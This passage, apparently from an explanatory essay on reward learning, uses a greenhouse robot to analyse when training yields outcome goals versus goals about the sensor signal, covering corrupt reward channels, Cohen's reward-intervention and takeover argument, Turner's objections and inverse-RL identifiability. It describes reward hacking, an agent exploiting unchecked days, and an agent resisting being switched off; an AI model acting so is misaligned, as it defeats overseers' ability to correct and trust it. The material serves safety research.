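The outcome goal and the signal goal are not the only two that fit the greenhouse data. Take again the weighted reward aW + bM, with the costs of the actions kept separate. The target is 1 on watered days and 0 on dry days. Since W = M on every training day, the reward model predicts a + b on each watered day and 0 on each dry one. Its total squared error over the 10,000 days is

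6,000 × (a + b − 1)².

The error is zero whenever a + b = 1, so the data again determine only the sum of the weights. The usual least-squares formula fails for the same reason. It requires inverting a two-by-two matrix whose entries are the sums of W², WM, WM and M². All four sums equal 6,000, so the determinant is 6,000² − 6,000² = 0 and the matrix has no inverse.

Blended goals, which value both the water and the wet reading, fill the line between the outcome goal (a = 1) and the signal goal (b = 1). The line continues past both ends, to goals such as a = 1.5, b = −0.5, under which the best day has watered plants and a dry reading.

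A common convention is to pick the *minimum-norm* solution, the one with the smallest a² + b². Substituting a = 1 − b gives (1 − b)² + b², which is smallest at b = 0.5, so the credit is split equally. But the equal split depends on the sensor's units. If the sensor shows 10 instead of 1 when it is wet, the condition becomes a + 10b = 1, and the minimum-norm solution is a = 1/101, b = 10/101. A wet reading then contributes 100/101, or about 0.99, and the water only about 0.01.

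These differences affect what the robot does once the panel comes off. With the original units, watering is worth a + b − 0.2 = 0.8 for every goal on the line, while wetting only the sensor is worth b − 0.1. The robot therefore wets only the sensor if and only if b exceeds 0.9. It keeps watering if the split is equal, but uses the cloth to wet the sensor if b = 0.99.

A leaking pipe changes the threshold. If the leak has already wet the sensor, doing nothing is worth b and watering is worth a + b − 0.2, so the robot waters only if a is greater than 0.2, that is, if b is less than 0.8.

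| Weight on the reading | Cloth within reach | Leak has already wet the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| b below 0.8 | waters the plants | waters the plants |
| b between 0.8 and 0.9 | waters the plants | leaves them dry |
| b above 0.9 | wets only the sensor | leaves them dry |

If a grower takes off the panel and sees the robot water the plants, the grower can therefore conclude that b is at most 0.9, assuming the robot knows its options and chooses the best one. The robot may still put most of its weight on the reading.

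Within this model, one accurate reward from a leak day would be enough to determine a and b. On that day W = 0 and M = 1, so the reward equals b, and a is 1 − b. This assumes that the reward is a simple sum. If it also includes a term cWM for days when both are present, the training data establish only that a + b + c = 1, and the leak day determines b but not a or c.

The extra term matters for a robot with a = b = 0 and c = 1, which values watered plants only when the sensor also reads "wet". It ignores the cloth, because wetting only the sensor is worth −0.1, and it waters the plants during a leak, because watering is worth 0.8. But if the sensor jams on "dry", watering is worth −0.2 and the robot stops watering. Only a day in the upper right cell distinguishes this robot from one with the outcome goal.

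Testing a reward model on unseen days from the same greenhouse doesn't reveal its weights, because every goal on the line predicts those days perfectly. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes how a learned reward can score almost perfectly on held-out data by using features that merely accompany the ones that matter. When reinforcement learning then optimises that reward, the new policy changes which situations occur, and the correlation may no longer hold. In the greenhouse, a policy that optimises a reward with b above 0.9 would produce days in the lower left cell whenever possible.

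### When separating cases are rare

An outcome and its signal may disagree only occasionally, so positivity barely holds. *Feasible Dose-Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations* (2025) calls this a *near violation* and warns that estimates lose precision and may become unstable. For a regression on two features with correlation ρ, the variance of each estimated weight is 1/(1 − ρ²) times what it would be if the features were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.99 this factor is about 50, so the grower needs about 50 times as much data for the same precision.

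If half of all days are watered and half of all readings are wet, a correlation of 0.99 means that W and M disagree on one day in 200. If they disagree on one day in 10,000, the correlation is 0.9998 and the variance is about 2,500 times as large as it would be if W and M were uncorrelated.

The same correlation can leave more separating cases when the features vary continuously. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give a formula for the share of pairs in which two features favour different answers. If the differences between answers follow a joint normal distribution, this share is 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation. The share is half when the features are uncorrelated, 14 per cent at a correlation of 0.9, 4.5 per cent at 0.99, and zero only when the correlation is perfect. But many of these disagreements are small, and a noisy label on a small difference provides little information.

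A training run may also contain no separating cases if they are rare. If each episode has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being one, the probability that 10,000 independent episodes contain none is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The grower would need about 30,000 episodes for a 95 per cent chance of at least one.

One case is rarely enough when labels are noisy. Suppose each separating episode yields one comparison between watering the plants and wetting only the sensor, and the grower's labels follow the outcome goal. With the noise model from the previous section and β = 1, each label raises the natural log odds of the outcome goal over the measurement goal by 0.114 on average. Moving from even odds to 100 to 1 therefore takes about 40 labels. At one separating episode per 10,000, collecting them takes about 400,000 episodes.

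Even if the data contain enough separating cases to identify the goal, training may put little weight on them. A robot that wets only the sensor in such a case gets −0.1 under the outcome goal instead of 0.8, a loss of 0.9. If this happens once in 10,000 days, the average loss is 0.00009 a day, and a training run that stops slightly short of the optimum could easily leave the behavior uncorrected.

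Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a general version of this. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, and let α be the share of training levels on which pursuing a proxy goal can do badly under the true goal. They assume training finds a policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. If α is no greater than ε, a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere can meet this condition, because it loses at most 1 on each of those levels and hence at most α on average. The theorem shows that training could produce such a policy, but not how likely it is to do so.

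Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained agents in three simulated mazes, varying the share of separating levels. In one, a mouse is rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese that usually lies in the top left corner, so going to the corner is a proxy goal. With standard training on randomly drawn levels, agents pursued the proxy unless separating levels made up at least about 10 per cent of the total. The threshold was similar in a maze with keys and chests, but 1 per cent was enough in a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish. They cite an earlier result in which 2 per cent was enough in a version of CoinRun. The proxies here, such as corners and dishes, are features of the world and not measurements of it, so these thresholds may not apply when an agent could pursue either an outcome or the signal that measures it.

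Selecting training levels by regret can reduce the number of separating cases that training needs. *Regret* is how far a policy's expected return falls short of the best possible on a level. A policy that heads for an empty corner has high regret on levels where the cheese lies elsewhere, so selecting for high regret picks those levels more often. In the corner maze, every regret-based method that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried produced a policy that pursued the cheese when 1 per cent of the original levels were separating. Their strongest method succeeded in all three mazes even at one level in 100,000, but it used the exact best return on each level, which is seldom available in practice.

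If the original distribution contains no separating levels, a method that only replays levels it has already drawn cannot select any. A method that also edits levels could prevent the failure if its edits could move the cheese out of the corner. Such edits remove a structural violation by changing which levels training can produce. The method still needs a reward that is reliable on the new levels, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume. In the greenhouse, a reward computed from the moisture sensor would be unreliable on days when a damp cloth covered the sensor.

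## When outcome and signal disagree during training

Suppose the panel comes off during training, and one day the robot wets only the sensor. The reward for this would be −0.1 under the outcome goal and 0.9 under the signal goal. If a program computes rewards from the sensor, the robot receives 0.9, which doesn't fit the outcome goal. If the grower instead sets rewards by feeling the soil, the robot receives −0.1, which doesn't fit the signal goal.

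Noisy labels change the odds more gradually. Under the earlier noise model with β = 1, a label for watering multiplies the odds of the outcome goal over the signal goal by 1.5, and a label for the cloth multiplies them by 0.55.

| What the labels follow | Share of labels for the cloth | Average change in the log odds of the outcome goal | Labels needed to go from even odds to 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
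| The sensor | 0.52 | −0.122 | about 38, against the outcome goal |
| The soil | 0.29 | +0.114 | about 40, for the outcome goal |

The first row follows a general rule. If the feedback is a function of the signal, some signal goal matches it in every possible situation. Without noise, P(D | S) is then always 1, while P(D | O) is at most 1, so the ratio of O to S never rises. It stays the same on days when outcome and signal agree and drops on days when the two goals predict different feedback. With noise, a single label can favour the outcome goal by chance, but the average change is never positive.

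Cases that separate the two goals can therefore do harm. A grower who removes the panel to fill the empty cells, but still bases rewards on the sensor, collects evidence for the wrong goal. The robot also learns to use the cloth, because doing so earns a reward of 0.9 instead of 0.8.

Occasional checks help if the robot cannot predict them. Suppose the grower feels the soil on a fraction k of the days when the robot wets only the sensor, and the sensor determines the reward on the rest. The average reward for using the cloth is then 0.9 − k, so watering is better once k exceeds 0.1. A reward model of the form aW + bM fits these data best with a = k and b = 1 − k. If k is 0.15, a robot with those weights waters the plants when the cloth is within reach, but leaves them dry when a leak has already wet the sensor. If the robot can tell in advance which days the grower will check, it can use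 the cloth on the others.

### Corrupt reward channels

The soil check helps because the grower knows that it is more reliable than the sensor. Everitt and colleagues showed in 2017 that without some knowledge of this kind, no learner can be sure of doing well. Their *no-free-lunch theorem* assumes that the true reward function could be any function with values between 0 and 1, and that any corruption function could turn the true reward in each state into the observed one. A policy's worst-case regret is its largest shortfall in true reward across all the environments that the agent might face. Under these assumptions, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

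The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image. If the true reward in state s is R(s), the mirror environment has true reward 1 − R(s) and corruption function C⁻(s, x) = C(s, 1 − x). The observed reward in the mirror environment is C(s, 1 − (1 − R(s))) = C(s, R(s)), as in the original. The agent sees the same things in both environments, so it acts the same way. If it collects a total true reward of G over t steps in the original, it collects t − G in the mirror environment.

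Let H be the highest total any policy could collect in the original and L the lowest. The highest total in the mirror image is then t − L. The policy's regret is H − G in the original and (t − L) − (t − G) = G − L in the mirror image. The two regrets add to H − L, so at least one is (H − L)/2 or more. Applying this to the environment with the largest gap between H and L gives the theorem.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the house robot that gets the maximum reading in the shower. The robot could treat that reading as corrupt and bake cakes instead. But the cake reward could equally be the corrupt one, and the shower could be what its owners want. Everitt and colleagues do not find the theorem surprising, because allowing every possible corruption removes any connection between observed and true reward.

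Their next result adds assumptions that should make the task easier. The designers guarantee that some states are free of corruption and that only a limited number of the others, called risky states, are corrupt. The agent can reach any state and stay there, and high true rewards are common. Even so, an agent that maximises observed reward and one that maximises expected true reward can both lose an average of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of risky states. With ten risky states, that is 0.9 out of a maximum reward of 1.

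The second agent's failure is more surprising, since it already has an outcome goal and uses the observed reward only as evidence. But it cannot learn which readings are corrupt, so it settles in whichever state looks best given its prior beliefs. Everitt and colleagues construct another environment with the same observed rewards, in which the agent's chosen state has the lowest true reward and the state with the lowest observed reward has the highest. The construction needs only two corrupt states. A robot whose goal is watered plants can still leave them dry if its only evidence about them comes from a faulty channel.

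### Feedback from elsewhere

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent observes the reward of a state only while in that state. If the observed reward is inflated, no other observation contradicts it. Everitt and colleagues propose *decoupled* feedback, in which an agent in one state can receive information about the reward of another.

Their example has two states, s₁ and s₂, with true rewards of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one state corrupts what it observes there. An ordinary agent sees a reward of 0 in s₁ and 1 in s₂. The true rewards could be (0, 1), (0, 0) if s₂ is corrupt, or (1, 1) if s₁ is corrupt. An agent with decoupled feedback sees both states' rewards from each state. If it sees (0, 1) from both, the true rewards must be (0, 1), because anything else would require both states to be corrupt.

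Under the general theorem, an agent can learn the whole true reward function in finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, where q is the maximum number of corrupt states. With q = 2, five observing states are enough, since at least three of them give the true reward and form a majority. The average regret of the agent that maximises expected true reward then falls to zero.

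Several training methods have this structure. An agent may watch a supervisor who knows the true reward, read stories that convey what people value, or receive an occasional careful evaluation of a situation. Any of these channels can be corrupted. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that finds a state in which it hears only stories about its own greatness. But if the agent also hears stories in other states, it can compare the two sets.

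The escape depends on where errors come from. The theorem assumes corruption depends on the state the agent is in when it receives the information, not on the state being assessed. A short circuit in the shower fits this assumption. A grower who believes a wet reading always means watered plants does not fit it. That grower will praise a day with the cloth wherever the robot is when it hears the verdict, so a majority vote confirms the mistake. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that biased evaluations and irrational supervisors probably need different assumptions, and Friedl and colleagues have since proved a theorem about evaluator mistakes that a model can learn to predict.

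### The box and the camera

The true-reward agent in these theorems assumes that rewards are evidence about something else. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) considered an idealised agent that must infer from its observations what its designers are rewarding. The agent may conclude that its designers were satisfied simply because the reward was sent, and Cohen et al. argue that "no observation can refute that".

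In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explained the argument with an example that removes every other difficulty. In it, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent doesn't know how its actions affect the world and has to learn this as it goes.

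Two hypotheses explain the agent's past rewards equally well. Under the *distal* hypothesis, the reward equals the number on the box. This leads to an outcome goal, because the box is always right about how good the world is, so raising that number means improving the world. Under the *proximal* hypothesis, the reward equals the number the camera sees, which leads to a signal goal.

The agent can distinguish the two hypotheses by putting a piece of paper in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.3 and the paper shows 1, the agent receives a reward of 1, which refutes the distal hypothesis that the reward is the number on the box. No experiment of this kind can have the opposite result, because the box affects the reward only through the number the camera sees.

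An experiment could refute even the proximal hypothesis. If somebody altered the signal in the wire behind the camera, the reward would no longer match what the camera sees. The hypothesis that survived would then be about the number in the wire, which is even further from the state of the world. Experiments can refute every hypothesis except one about the last link in the chain, the delivery of the reward itself.

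The same difficulty affects the grower's soil check. When the moisture sensor disagrees with the soil, feedback based on the soil counts against a goal about the sensor's reading. It never counts against a goal about the grade the grower enters, because that grade is the feedback. If the grades are always correct, the feedback fits the outcome goal equally well, but if the grower ever enters a wrong grade, it fits the goal about grades better. An independent check can therefore eliminate one particular signal goal, but not all of them.

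### The six assumptions

In the interview, Cohen set out six assumptions, which in paraphrase are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a human would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not start with a strong bias in favour of the distal hypothesis over the proximal one.
4. Experiments to separate the two hypotheses are relatively cheap.
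5. If the agent has a rich enough choice of actions, it is probably possible for it to take over the world, and a sufficiently advanced agent is likely to find a way.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a less capable one in any game that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions imply that the agent would run the experiment and so accept the proximal hypothesis, and the last two imply that this would end in disaster. An agent that wants the camera to see a high number for as long as possible would try to stop anyone from interfering, because people who noticed would otherwise switch it off. Cohen and colleagues argue that the ambiguity extends beyond rewards to any protocol people use to tell an agent its goal.

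A calculation for the greenhouse shows how the second and fourth assumptions work together. Suppose the robot has N days left, assigns probability q to its reward following the reading rather than the water, and can find out which by using the cloth once. If the reward follows the reading, the robot gains 0.1 on each of the N days. If it follows the water, the robot loses 0.9 once and goes back to watering. The test is worthwhile when 0.1Nq > 0.9(1 − q), which requires q to exceed about 0.009 with 1,000 days left and about 0.64 with five days left.

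This is why Cohen regards short-sighted agents as safer. If an agent cares only about its next few rewards, an experiment takes up too much of the time that matters to it, so the fourth assumption fails. Cohen expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to lead to rational exploration, but he does not consider it inevitable, because he has designed an agent that breaks the second assumption.

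The third assumption depends heavily on the setting. A chess program could in principle consider the hypothesis that it is on a planet with a computer that simulates a chess game and issues rewards. But "winning gives reward" is far simpler, and Cohen expects that such an agent would never use a move to test the alternative. For example, if a prior halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit needed to describe it, thirty extra bits make the proximal hypothesis about a billion times less likely, and the greenhouse robot would need about nine billion days ahead of it to justify the test. An agent that already models cameras and computers in detail to do its job needs few extra bits to describe the proximal hypothesis, so the bias against it largely disappears.

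One of the podcast's hosts suggested putting paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that these cases don't count. Cohen replied that people would have to tell it this through another signal, such as a button. The proximal hypothesis can then become "the reward is what the camera sees, unless somebody presses the button", which fits all the data. This makes it slightly more complicated, while the distal hypothesis is unchanged. Cohen thought it worth investigating whether many such complications could bias the agent strongly enough towards the distal hypothesis.

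### Does training produce an agent that seeks reward?

Cohen's agent deliberately investigates where its reward comes from and then pursues that source. The hosts of Hear This Idea put to him an objection from Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who denies that reinforcement learning generally produces such agents. Turner argues that reward can change a network without the network representing or seeking reward. In the policy-gradient update G(ξ)∇log π(ξ), the reward determines how strongly training reinforces the actions the robot has just taken. If computations about dry soil and watering cans led to those actions, training strengthens those computations. The robot may later learn that a wet sensor produces reward and still not try to wet the sensor, just as a person can know that a drug would be intensely pleasurable and not want to take it.

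Turner argues that selecting for high reward does not favour reward-seekers in particular, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only on reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours agents that head for red objects as much as agents that seek reward. His argument relies on the same equivalence as the argument from Bayes' rule, and it does not favour the outcome goal either.

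Turner defines a *reward optimiser* as a system that collects a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. It need not represent reward explicitly. In the greenhouse, where reward follows the reading, the robot would have to choose between wetting only the sensor with the cloth and watering the plants with the sensor unplugged. With weights a and b that add up to 1, the first option is worth b − 0.1 and the second a − 0.2, so the robot prefers reward if b exceeds 0.45. When the sensor works, the robot uses the cloth only if b exceeds 0.9. Robots with b between 0.45 and 0.9 therefore prefer reward in Turner's choice but water the plants when the sensor works.

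His objection is strongest when the agent never tries the separating action. Suppose the cloth is within reach, but the robot has only a one-in-a-million chance of picking it up each day. The chance that it ever does so in 10,000 days of training is about 1 per cent. If it never does, no update can reinforce using the cloth, however high the reward would have been. Theorems that guarantee an optimal policy require much more thorough exploration, and Turner points out that a real-world agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself. Cohen's agent doesn't depend on luck in this way, because it looks for informative experiments.

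Turner agrees that if the robot does try the cloth and receives 0.9, training will make it more likely to do so again. But the robot might learn only a habit of wetting this sensor, with no tendency to seek reward by other means.

Cohen replies that an agent facing new tasks must treat some observation as evidence of what it should be doing. In a long series of unfamiliar video games, for example, that observation could be the score. The agent may be able to interfere with it. Cohen also doubts that a system could collect reward far better than any person without trying to. An agent that settles on one interpretation of its past rewards and never tests the others will do badly if that interpretation is wrong.

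This reply is strongest for agents that continue to learn their goals after training. It is weaker for an agent that already has a goal and uses the score only to learn how to achieve that goal. Such an agent can form excellent hypotheses about where its reward comes from without wanting reward.

Both sides use human evolution as a test case. Natural selection favoured people who had many descendants, yet few people pursue that aim directly. Turner takes this as proof that selecting for something does not guarantee agents that seek it. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and works only through real lives, so people have not yet adapted to sperm banks. A reinforcement learning algorithm with a model of the world could train a policy on imagined situations in which a familiar stand-in for reward no longer works.

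Language models weaken one of Turner's original arguments. He had reasoned that an agent early in training would have learned nothing about reward, so it would have no thoughts about reward for training to reinforce. But a language model learns about rewards and reinforcement learning from text before that kind of training begins. If it then reasons about what the grader will reward and scores well, training can reinforce that reasoning. Turner has since accepted this point and considers reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022, partly because the text also describes intelligent machines as seeking reward.

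He still predicts that standard reinforcement learning will not produce one spontaneously. He thinks models that hard-code the answers to software tests have found an unintended solution, which does not show that they value reward. Højmark and colleagues also have to address this distinction when they measure reward-seeking. Turner would count his prediction as wrong if a system trained in the standard way chose reward over the task more than 70 per cent of the time in varied settings and also tried to influence the reward signal.

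## What reward learning can and cannot recover

The outcome goal and the signal goal are only two of the reward functions that fit the same data. Several theorems describe the whole set. They assume unlimited data, so the ambiguity does not come from sampling error.

### Rewards that explain behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from an agent's behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the theorem for rewards that depend only on the state. A policy is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

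(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the reward of each state, P holds the transition probabilities under the policy, and Pₐ holds them for an agent that always takes action a. The product (I − γP)⁻¹R is the expected return from each state under the policy. The condition therefore requires the policy's action to lead, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. Oh's lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives this from the fact that the current state's reward doesn't depend on the action, so only the next states matter.

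A greenhouse with three states shows how weak the condition is. In the *dry* state, the plants lack water and the sensor reads dry. In the *watered* state, the plants have water and the sensor reads wet. In the *cloth* state, the plants lack water but a damp cloth covers the sensor. Every run starts in the dry state. Idling there changes nothing, and watering leads to the watered state with probability 0.8. With probability 0.2, the hose is blocked and the soil stays dry. Every action in the watered state leads back to the dry state, because the soil dries out overnight. The panel keeps the robot out of the cloth state. If somebody else put the cloth there, idling would leave it in place. The discount factor is 0.9.

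Suppose an observer sees the robot water whenever the soil is dry, and ignore the penalty for watering for now. If the dry state has reward x and the watered state has reward y, the condition for the states that the robot visits reduces to y ≥ x, which does not involve the reward of the cloth state. The outcome goal gives the dry, watered and cloth states rewards of 0, 1 and 0, and the signal goal gives them 0, 1 and 1, so both satisfy the condition. A constant reward also satisfies it, because every policy is optimal when every state has the same reward.

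Ng and Russell therefore needed a further rule to choose among the candidates. As Amin and Singh describe it, the rule favours rewards under which the observed actions beat the next-best alternatives by a wide margin, and it subtracts a penalty for large rewards. If we apply the rule to the states that the robot visits, the penalty sets the reward of every unvisited state to 0, whichever goal the robot has. The outcome goal does give the cloth state a reward of 0, but the signal goal also gives 0 to a state in which the plants have water and the sensor has jammed on "dry".

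### Four ways to change a reward function

Skalse and colleagues describe what a data source cannot determine about a reward function by listing the *transformations* of the function that leave the data unchanged. Their reward function R(s, a, s′) can depend on the state s, the action a and the next state s′. The table below shows one transformation of each kind, applied to the outcome goal with the usual penalty of 0.2 for watering.

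| Transition | Probability | Outcome goal | Scaled by 10 | Shaped | Redistributed | Changed where training never goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, water → watered | 0.8 | 0.8 | 8 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Dry, water → dry | 0.2 | −0.2 | −2 | −0.2 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Dry, idle → dry | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Watered, any action → dry | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cloth, idle → cloth | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

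*Positive linear scaling* sets R′ = cR for some c > 0. This changes the units of reward but not the preferences between returns.

*Potential shaping* sets R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where the potential Φ is any function of the state that is zero in terminal states. In the table, Φ is 1 in the watered state and 0 elsewhere. The robot gains an extra 0.9 when it arrives in the watered state and loses 1 when it leaves. The loss comes one step later, when a reward of 1 counts for 0.9, so the two changes cancel. Over a whole trajectory, all the added terms cancel except the first, which gives G′(ξ) = G(ξ) − Φ(s₀). The agent cannot change its starting state s₀, so shaping never changes which action is best.

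With *S′-redistribution*, the reward can move between the possible results of an action as long as its average stays the same:

E[R′(s, a, S′)] = E[R(s, a, S′)].

Under the outcome goal, watering dry soil has an average immediate reward of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × (−0.2) = 0.6. The redistributed reward is 0.5 for watered plants and 1 for a blocked hose, which also averages 0.6. Although this reward is higher for a blocked hose than for watered plants, the best actions are the same under both rewards, because the robot controls whether it waters but not whether the hose works. This kind of ambiguity disappears if reward depends only on the state and the action, as researchers often assume, but Skalse and colleagues warn that the assumption may be false.

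A *mask* of a set X of transitions allows any change to the rewards within X and none outside it:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) for every (s, a, s′) not in X.

Skalse and colleagues distinguish *impossible* transitions, which have zero probability given the state and action, from *unreachable* ones, which appear in no possible trajectory from a starting state. While the panel is on, moving from the dry state to the cloth state is impossible. Idling in the cloth state is possible but unreachable. The last column of the table masks the idling transition and gives it a reward of 1, as the signal goal does.

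A broader class contains every transformation that keeps the same actions optimal. A new reward R′ belongs to this class if some function Ψ of the state satisfies

E[R′(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when a was optimal under R. The function Ψ then gives the value of each state under the new reward. In the greenhouse, the best policy has an expected return of about 3.49 from the dry state. Idling for ever with a reward of r per step returns 10r, so the reward for idling could be any number below about 0.349, and watering would still be the only optimal action.

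### What each kind of data settles

Optimal agents reveal little about the size of their rewards, because they take the best action however much better it is than the next best. A *Boltzmann-rational* agent sometimes takes worse actions, because it follows the softmax rule described earlier, with action values that assume optimal behaviour afterwards. With β = 1, such a robot waters dry soil with probability 0.59 under the outcome goal, and with probability 0.97 if all the rewards are ten times as large. An observer who knows β can therefore detect the scaling.

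The next table gives results for recorded behaviour and for noisy comparisons under the earlier label model. "Open" means that the original and transformed rewards would both fit even unlimited data of that kind.

| Data | Positive scaling | Potential shaping | S′-redistribution | Changes on unreachable transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories of an optimal agent | open | open | open | open |
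| Trajectories of a Boltzmann-rational agent | settled | open | open | open |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | settled | open if Φ is equal in all starting states | settled | open |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | settled | settled | settled | open only for impossible transitions |

The first row of the table understates the ambiguity. An optimal agent's trajectories are also consistent with any other change to the reward that keeps the same actions optimal in the states the agent visits. This result assumes that the agent takes every optimal action at least sometimes, so that an observer can infer that an unused action is worse. Without that assumption, a reward of zero everywhere would fit any behaviour.

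Noise in the agent's behaviour rules out this extreme case. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that a constant reward cannot explain the behaviour of a *maximum-entropy* agent, which gives some weight to keeping its actions random. In the greenhouse, a constant reward would make such an agent water and idle equally often. Skalse and colleagues prove that the behaviour of a maximum-entropy agent determines its reward up to exactly the same transformations as the behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational agent.

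Comparisons rule out redistribution because the evaluator judges everything that happened, including what the robot did not control. Suppose a grower compares two runs. In the first, the robot waters successfully once and then idles. In the second, the hose is blocked and the robot then idles. Under the outcome goal, the returns are 0.8 and −0.2, so with β = 1 the grower prefers the first run with probability 0.73. Under the redistributed reward, the returns are 0.5 and 1, and that probability falls to 0.38.

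Comparing whole trajectories can also reveal some cases of potential shaping that demonstrations cannot, because a demonstrating agent never chooses between starting states. If runs could start in either the dry or the watered state, a potential of 1 in the watered state would lower the return of every run that starts there by 1, and comparing runs from the two starting states would reveal the change.

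Trajectory fragments settle more than whole trajectories because a fragment can stop before the shaping terms cancel. In their proof, Skalse and colleagues compare a single transition with an empty fragment, which has a return of zero. If P is the probability that the evaluator prefers the transition, its reward is

R(s, a, s′) = (1/β) log(P / (1 − P)).

With β = 1, a grower who prefers the successful watering transition with probability 0.69 reveals a reward of 0.8. Under the shaped reward, the grower prefers it with probability 0.85, which reveals a reward of 1.7.

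These results depend on evaluators making exactly the kind of errors that the model assumes. An evaluator who always prefers the higher return reveals less, because the labels then give the order of the returns but not the distances between them, so they cannot determine the reward's scale. In some environments, noiseless comparisons of fragments are unaffected by any change that preserves the order of the individual rewards and keeps zero rewards at zero. More noise is not better in general. The extra information comes from repeating each comparison without limit and knowing exactly how errors depend on the difference in return.

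Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources leaves less ambiguity about the reward than either source alone if each rules out a transformation that the other leaves open. In their example, the expected return of each action rules out shaping but not redistribution, while the total return of each episode rules out redistribution but not all shaping. They add that most sources have similar ambiguities if the environment stays fixed, and suggest using data from several environments.

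### An observer who can choose the environment

Amin and Singh studied an observer who can place the same optimal agent in a series of environments. One of the two kinds of ambiguity they distinguish is *representational unidentifiability*, where different reward functions lead to the same optimal behaviour in every environment. If R is a reward function on states, then αR + c has the same optimal policies in every environment, for any α > 0 and any constant c. Amin and Singh treat this difference as a choice of units, and rescale every non-constant reward so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. For example, (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1).

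*Experimental unidentifiability* covers rewards that one environment does not distinguish but another could. For example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or also a square y on the way. Moving the walls shows that the agent goes to y instead when x is at least eleven steps away and y is at most four.

If the observer can set the transition probabilities freely, two searches recover the reward. The first finds the best and worst states. To find the best, the observer arranges the states in pairs and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in its pair. Each experiment halves the number of candidates, and a similar search finds the worst state. In the second search, the observer offers the agent, in each remaining state, a choice between staying there permanently and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability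 α and the best with probability 1 − α. The observer adjusts α according to the agent's choices to narrow down how much that state is worth. These searches can run for all states at once, so the number of experiments grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε the permitted error. With 1,000 states and an error of 0.001, about thirty experiments are enough.

The observer can tell which of the two goals the greenhouse robot has by offering it one gamble. The observer puts the robot in the cloth state and lets it choose between staying there and taking an even chance of moving to the dry or the watered state. On the rescaled rewards, staying is worth 0 under the outcome goal and 1 under the signal goal, while the gamble is worth 0.5 under both. The robot therefore takes the gamble if it has the outcome goal and stays if it has the signal goal.

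Even this observer cannot rule out a constant reward through any series of experiments, because a constant reward makes every policy optimal in every environment. Amin and Singh therefore require the method to find the right reward only when the true reward is not constant. Their result also assumes that the reward depends only on the state. If it could depend on the whole transition, experiments in environments with the same discount factor could not rule out potential shaping, because it preserves the optimal policy in all of them.

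Amin and Singh consider it unrealistic for an observer to fully control an agent's environment, so they also study an observer who can choose only from a limited set of environments. Their algorithm repeatedly picks the environment expected to rule out the most remaining reward functions. They tested it on mazes of 100 squares, in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. With the best method that used a single maze, the largest error in any square's estimated reward still averaged more than 5. A limited set can also omit the experiment that matters, for example if every greenhouse in the set has panels.

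*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proved a similar result for agents that value some randomness in their actions. Demonstrations under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determine the reward up to a constant. A second discount factor helps because shaping cancels only for the discount factor it was built for. The shaped reward in the greenhouse adds 0.9 on arrival in the watered state and subtracts 1 a step later. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 would count the later loss as 0.5 and gain 0.4 overall. However, neither discount factor lets the robot see past the panel.

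A learner often does not need to recover the exact reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition on the training environments and a new environment under which the learned reward produces an optimal policy in the new one, even if the reward remains ambiguous. Without such a condition, the rewards that fit the training data may produce different policies. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) therefore still describe the problem as ill-posed in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* and propose a criterion for choosing which policy to deploy.

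### Agents of unknown rationality

All these methods rely on knowing how the agent turns its reward into behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who does not know this. It defines a *planner* p as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, so the planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer knows the agent's policy π completely and must split it into a planner p and a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

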